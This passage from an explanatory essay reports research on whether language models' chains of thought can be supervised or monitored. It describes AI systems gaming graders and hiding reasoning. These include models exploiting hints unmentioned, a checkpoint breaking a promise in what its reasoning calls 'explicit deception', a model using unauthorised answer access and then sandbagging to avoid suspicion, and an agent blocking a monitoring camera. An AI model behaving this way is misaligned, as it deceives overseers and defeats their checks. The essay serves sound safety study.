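The Anthropic researchers also measured how outcome training affects faithfulness. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 20% on GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. In a separate experiment, they trained models in six environments where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

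Process supervision wouldn't have caught this by itself. A judge reading a sound-looking argument for answer A that never mentions the professor would find no step to mark as wrong. Byrnes's objection that printed steps result from unseen thinking applies here, and that thinking often decided these models' answers.

The test is limited because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. For a long plan or a difficult calculation, the model may need the text as working memory. Low faithfulness on hints therefore doesn't make chains of thought useless for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading them as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. It introduced tests of how the effectiveness of this monitoring changes with longer thinking,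 more reinforcement learning and more pretraining.

Newer evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several findings about "graders", the programs or models that score a system's work. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal for the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests that the signal influenced its behavior.

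Højmark and colleagues also examined two checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from the development of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So for each checkpoint, at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any written reasoning about the grader.

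Models appear to have limited control over what they write in their chains of thought, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on reading them. OpenAI tested whether models can shape their chains of thought on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote that it had used the forbidden word "red", then used it four more times while discussing the mistake. Larger open models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. A chain of thought can still be incomplete without any attempt to control it.

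### From approved reasoning to reasoning left alone

In 2023 Lightman and others praised process supervision for rewarding a model for "following an aligned chain-of-thought". But little more than a year later, OpenAI argued that it could not train o1's chain of thought to satisfy users or comply with company policy. It wanted to read the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user, and wrote that for this to work the model must have "freedom to express its thoughts in ...".

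In 2023 OpenAI treated the chain of thought as something to improve, but by 2024 the company saw it as evidence about the model. That evidence is less reliable if training rewards the model for how its chain of thought looks. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported on an OpenAI study which found that penalising bad thoughts can lead a model to hide them.

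The purpose of the text had also changed. The solutions that OpenAI's labellers marked for PRM800K were the finished product, with one step per line for someone to read. A model like o1 writes a long draft first and then a separate answer. Its developer can reward a clear, checkable answer and leave the draft ungraded, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 grades the finished proof but not the thinking before it. Some of what Lightman and colleagues wanted is therefore compatible with the later policy.

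"Unaltered" was a bit too strong a word even for o1's chain of thought, because deliberative alignment had trained the model to imitate chains of thought that refer to safety rules. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge during reinforcement learning, which removed the direct incentive to write thoughts the judge would approve of. But the imitation stage had already influenced how the model reasoned about safety.

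In July 2025 the new position gained broad support when about 40 researchers from competing laboratories, universities and other organisations set it out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. For sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning because the network can do only so much computation before each token. Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't have to.

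Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. More outcome training might push the text away from ordinary language, and new kinds of models might reason without text. Developers might also supervise the chain of thought directly, either to improve performance or to make the reasoning more acceptable, and the paper cited process supervision as an example of this risk. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 comparison, and Bowen Baker, who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, both signed the paper. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

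The argument is stronger against some labels than others. Penalizing a model for an intention to cheat encourages it to stop writing about cheating, while penalizing it for halving 4 when it should take the square root mostly encourages correct algebra. The evidence that models learn to hide things comes from penalties on intentions, so it doesn't show that correctness labels like those in PRM800K would do the same harm. But a judge that grades whole chains of thought will probably penalize both bad intentions and errors, and a developer can't easily separate the two.

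The policy is also not easy to follow. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI accidentally gave the language models that graded some of its reinforcement learning runs access to the chains of thought. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in its training runs. OpenAI presented evidence that its mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

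Ought had predicted that if early advanced AI systems caused trouble, it would probably become clear that supervising process was better than supervising outcomes. Trouble did come when OpenAI found that its more capable reasoning models were increasingly adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks, and that nobody could realistically review 10,000 lines of complicated code for such tricks. But OpenAI responded by having another model read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. This uses the process to check a model but not to reward it, an option the 2022 essay didn't discuss in any detail.

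### Approval in advance

To protect against gaming, Ought proposed judging decisions before their results are known. In its example, an AI business adviser that learns from business returns will favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The adviser could instead be trained to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them.

MONA, the Google DeepMind method that rewards each step only for how good it looks at the time, is the most direct test of this idea. In the coding experiment, it stopped a model from writing easy tests for its own later program. Farquhar and colleagues also tried it in a small simulated world, in a situation much like the compromised sensors Ought warned about.

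In this world, an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent earns a point for each one it pushes in. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push more than one into the hole undetected.

Blocking the camera earns no points itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces it because it allows a higher total later. With MONA, the agent gets credit for blocking the camera only if the overseer approves, and an overseer who wants one delivery has no reason to. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box as intended.

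This supports Ought's prediction that approval in advance removes an incentive to tamper. It is much weaker evidence about human supervisors, because the overseer was a program in a tiny world with a known right answer and never had to distinguish a strange move that was a trick from one that was a good idea. There is also no public evidence that anyone has trained a leading reasoning model this way.

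### Siding with the grader

Ought's prediction that AI would game outcome measures has come true in some cases. Højmark and colleagues mention one in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with one of its agent setups.

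Such cases show that models exploit flawed measures, but not whether training makes them try to satisfy the grader in general. A model might have learned a few tricks that happen to earn reward, or it might work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart, and a reward-seeking model also looks just like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

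To separate these possibilities, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer a longer way.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
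3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used the compact form.

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the model's bias toward the grader is 50 percentage points. The researchers usually converted the rates to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

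Simply putting the grader's preference in the prompt worked badly because models could recognise the test. One model chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward that choice. The documents also had to describe two conflicting preferences. An earlier version of the experiment described only one, that European law favoured the compact form. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read this, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and used the compact form.

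The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Preferences among those three changed less. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

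They also tested a choice that matters more than programming style, between keeping a promise and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

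| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader had more influence on the late checkpoint than on the early one. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one did, so it wasn't simply less honest. A developer who tested it under that belief would have seen an apparently trustworthy model.

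In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late checkpoint's chain of thought stated that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, and then that the grader runs tests on the code. The model made the promise and broke it, which its chain of thought described as "explicit deception". Someone reading the reasoning would have caught this, and OpenAI's policy is meant to protect that benefit.

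Training that directly encourages cheating has a similar effect. Other researchers had trained models to exploit flawed tests. With this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 as part of a training course and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its training differs from o3's in many ways, and the replication can't show which differences mattered. The o3 checkpoints also hadn't received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

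The o3 results fit Ought's warning that training would push AI systems towards whatever earns a good evaluation. They don't show that process supervision would have prevented this, because there was no process-supervised model for comparison. A judge of reasoning steps is also a grader, so a model that favors what graders reward could learn to write steps that the judge scores highly. Policies have already learned to exploit PRMs with padding and empty replies.

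### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Physics of RL*, offers a simple model of how reward-seeking could spread. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of s_R. The rest rely on "local" skills that the model has learned for the particular task, and earn s_L. The average reward is

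p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L.

Training adjusts the log-odds of p in whichever direction raises this average. The push on the log-odds is

p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L),

so reward-seeking becomes more common whenever it earns more than local skill. But the push is weak if reward-seeking is rare. With p = 0.01, s_R = 0.7 and s_L = 0.5, it is about 0.002. The corresponding push to improve the local skill is (1 − p)·s_L(1 − s_L), or about 0.25, which is 125 times as strong. On a single task, the local skill will probably catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

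The result can change when there are many tasks. Skill at one task may be useless for another, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward may help with all of them. If that habit transfers perfectly and local skills don't transfer at all, the pushes towards reward-seeking from 125 such tasks add up to about 0.25, as much as the push on each local skill. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking gets the larger push.

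The model makes strong assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and treats the two skills as independent, but knowing what a grader wants does little to help an AI that can't do the task. A commenter similarly suggested that reward-seeking might be "parasitic on local skill". The post warns against taking the details too seriously and calls for experiments to measure how well each habit transfers.

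In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training methods. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing the so far mostly qualitative explanations of why traits spread.

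The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests how the gaming that Ought predicted could arise, but its mechanism doesn't require the reward to depend on outcomes. Any score that a model can anticipate across many tasks could favour the same habit, including a score for reasoning steps. A commenter on the post guessed that reward-seeking develops when only the result counts, and proposed also rewarding responses for staying on task. If the judge had to read the chain of thought to check this, the proposal would bring back process supervision and the pressure on the model's reasoning that OpenAI had decided to avoid.
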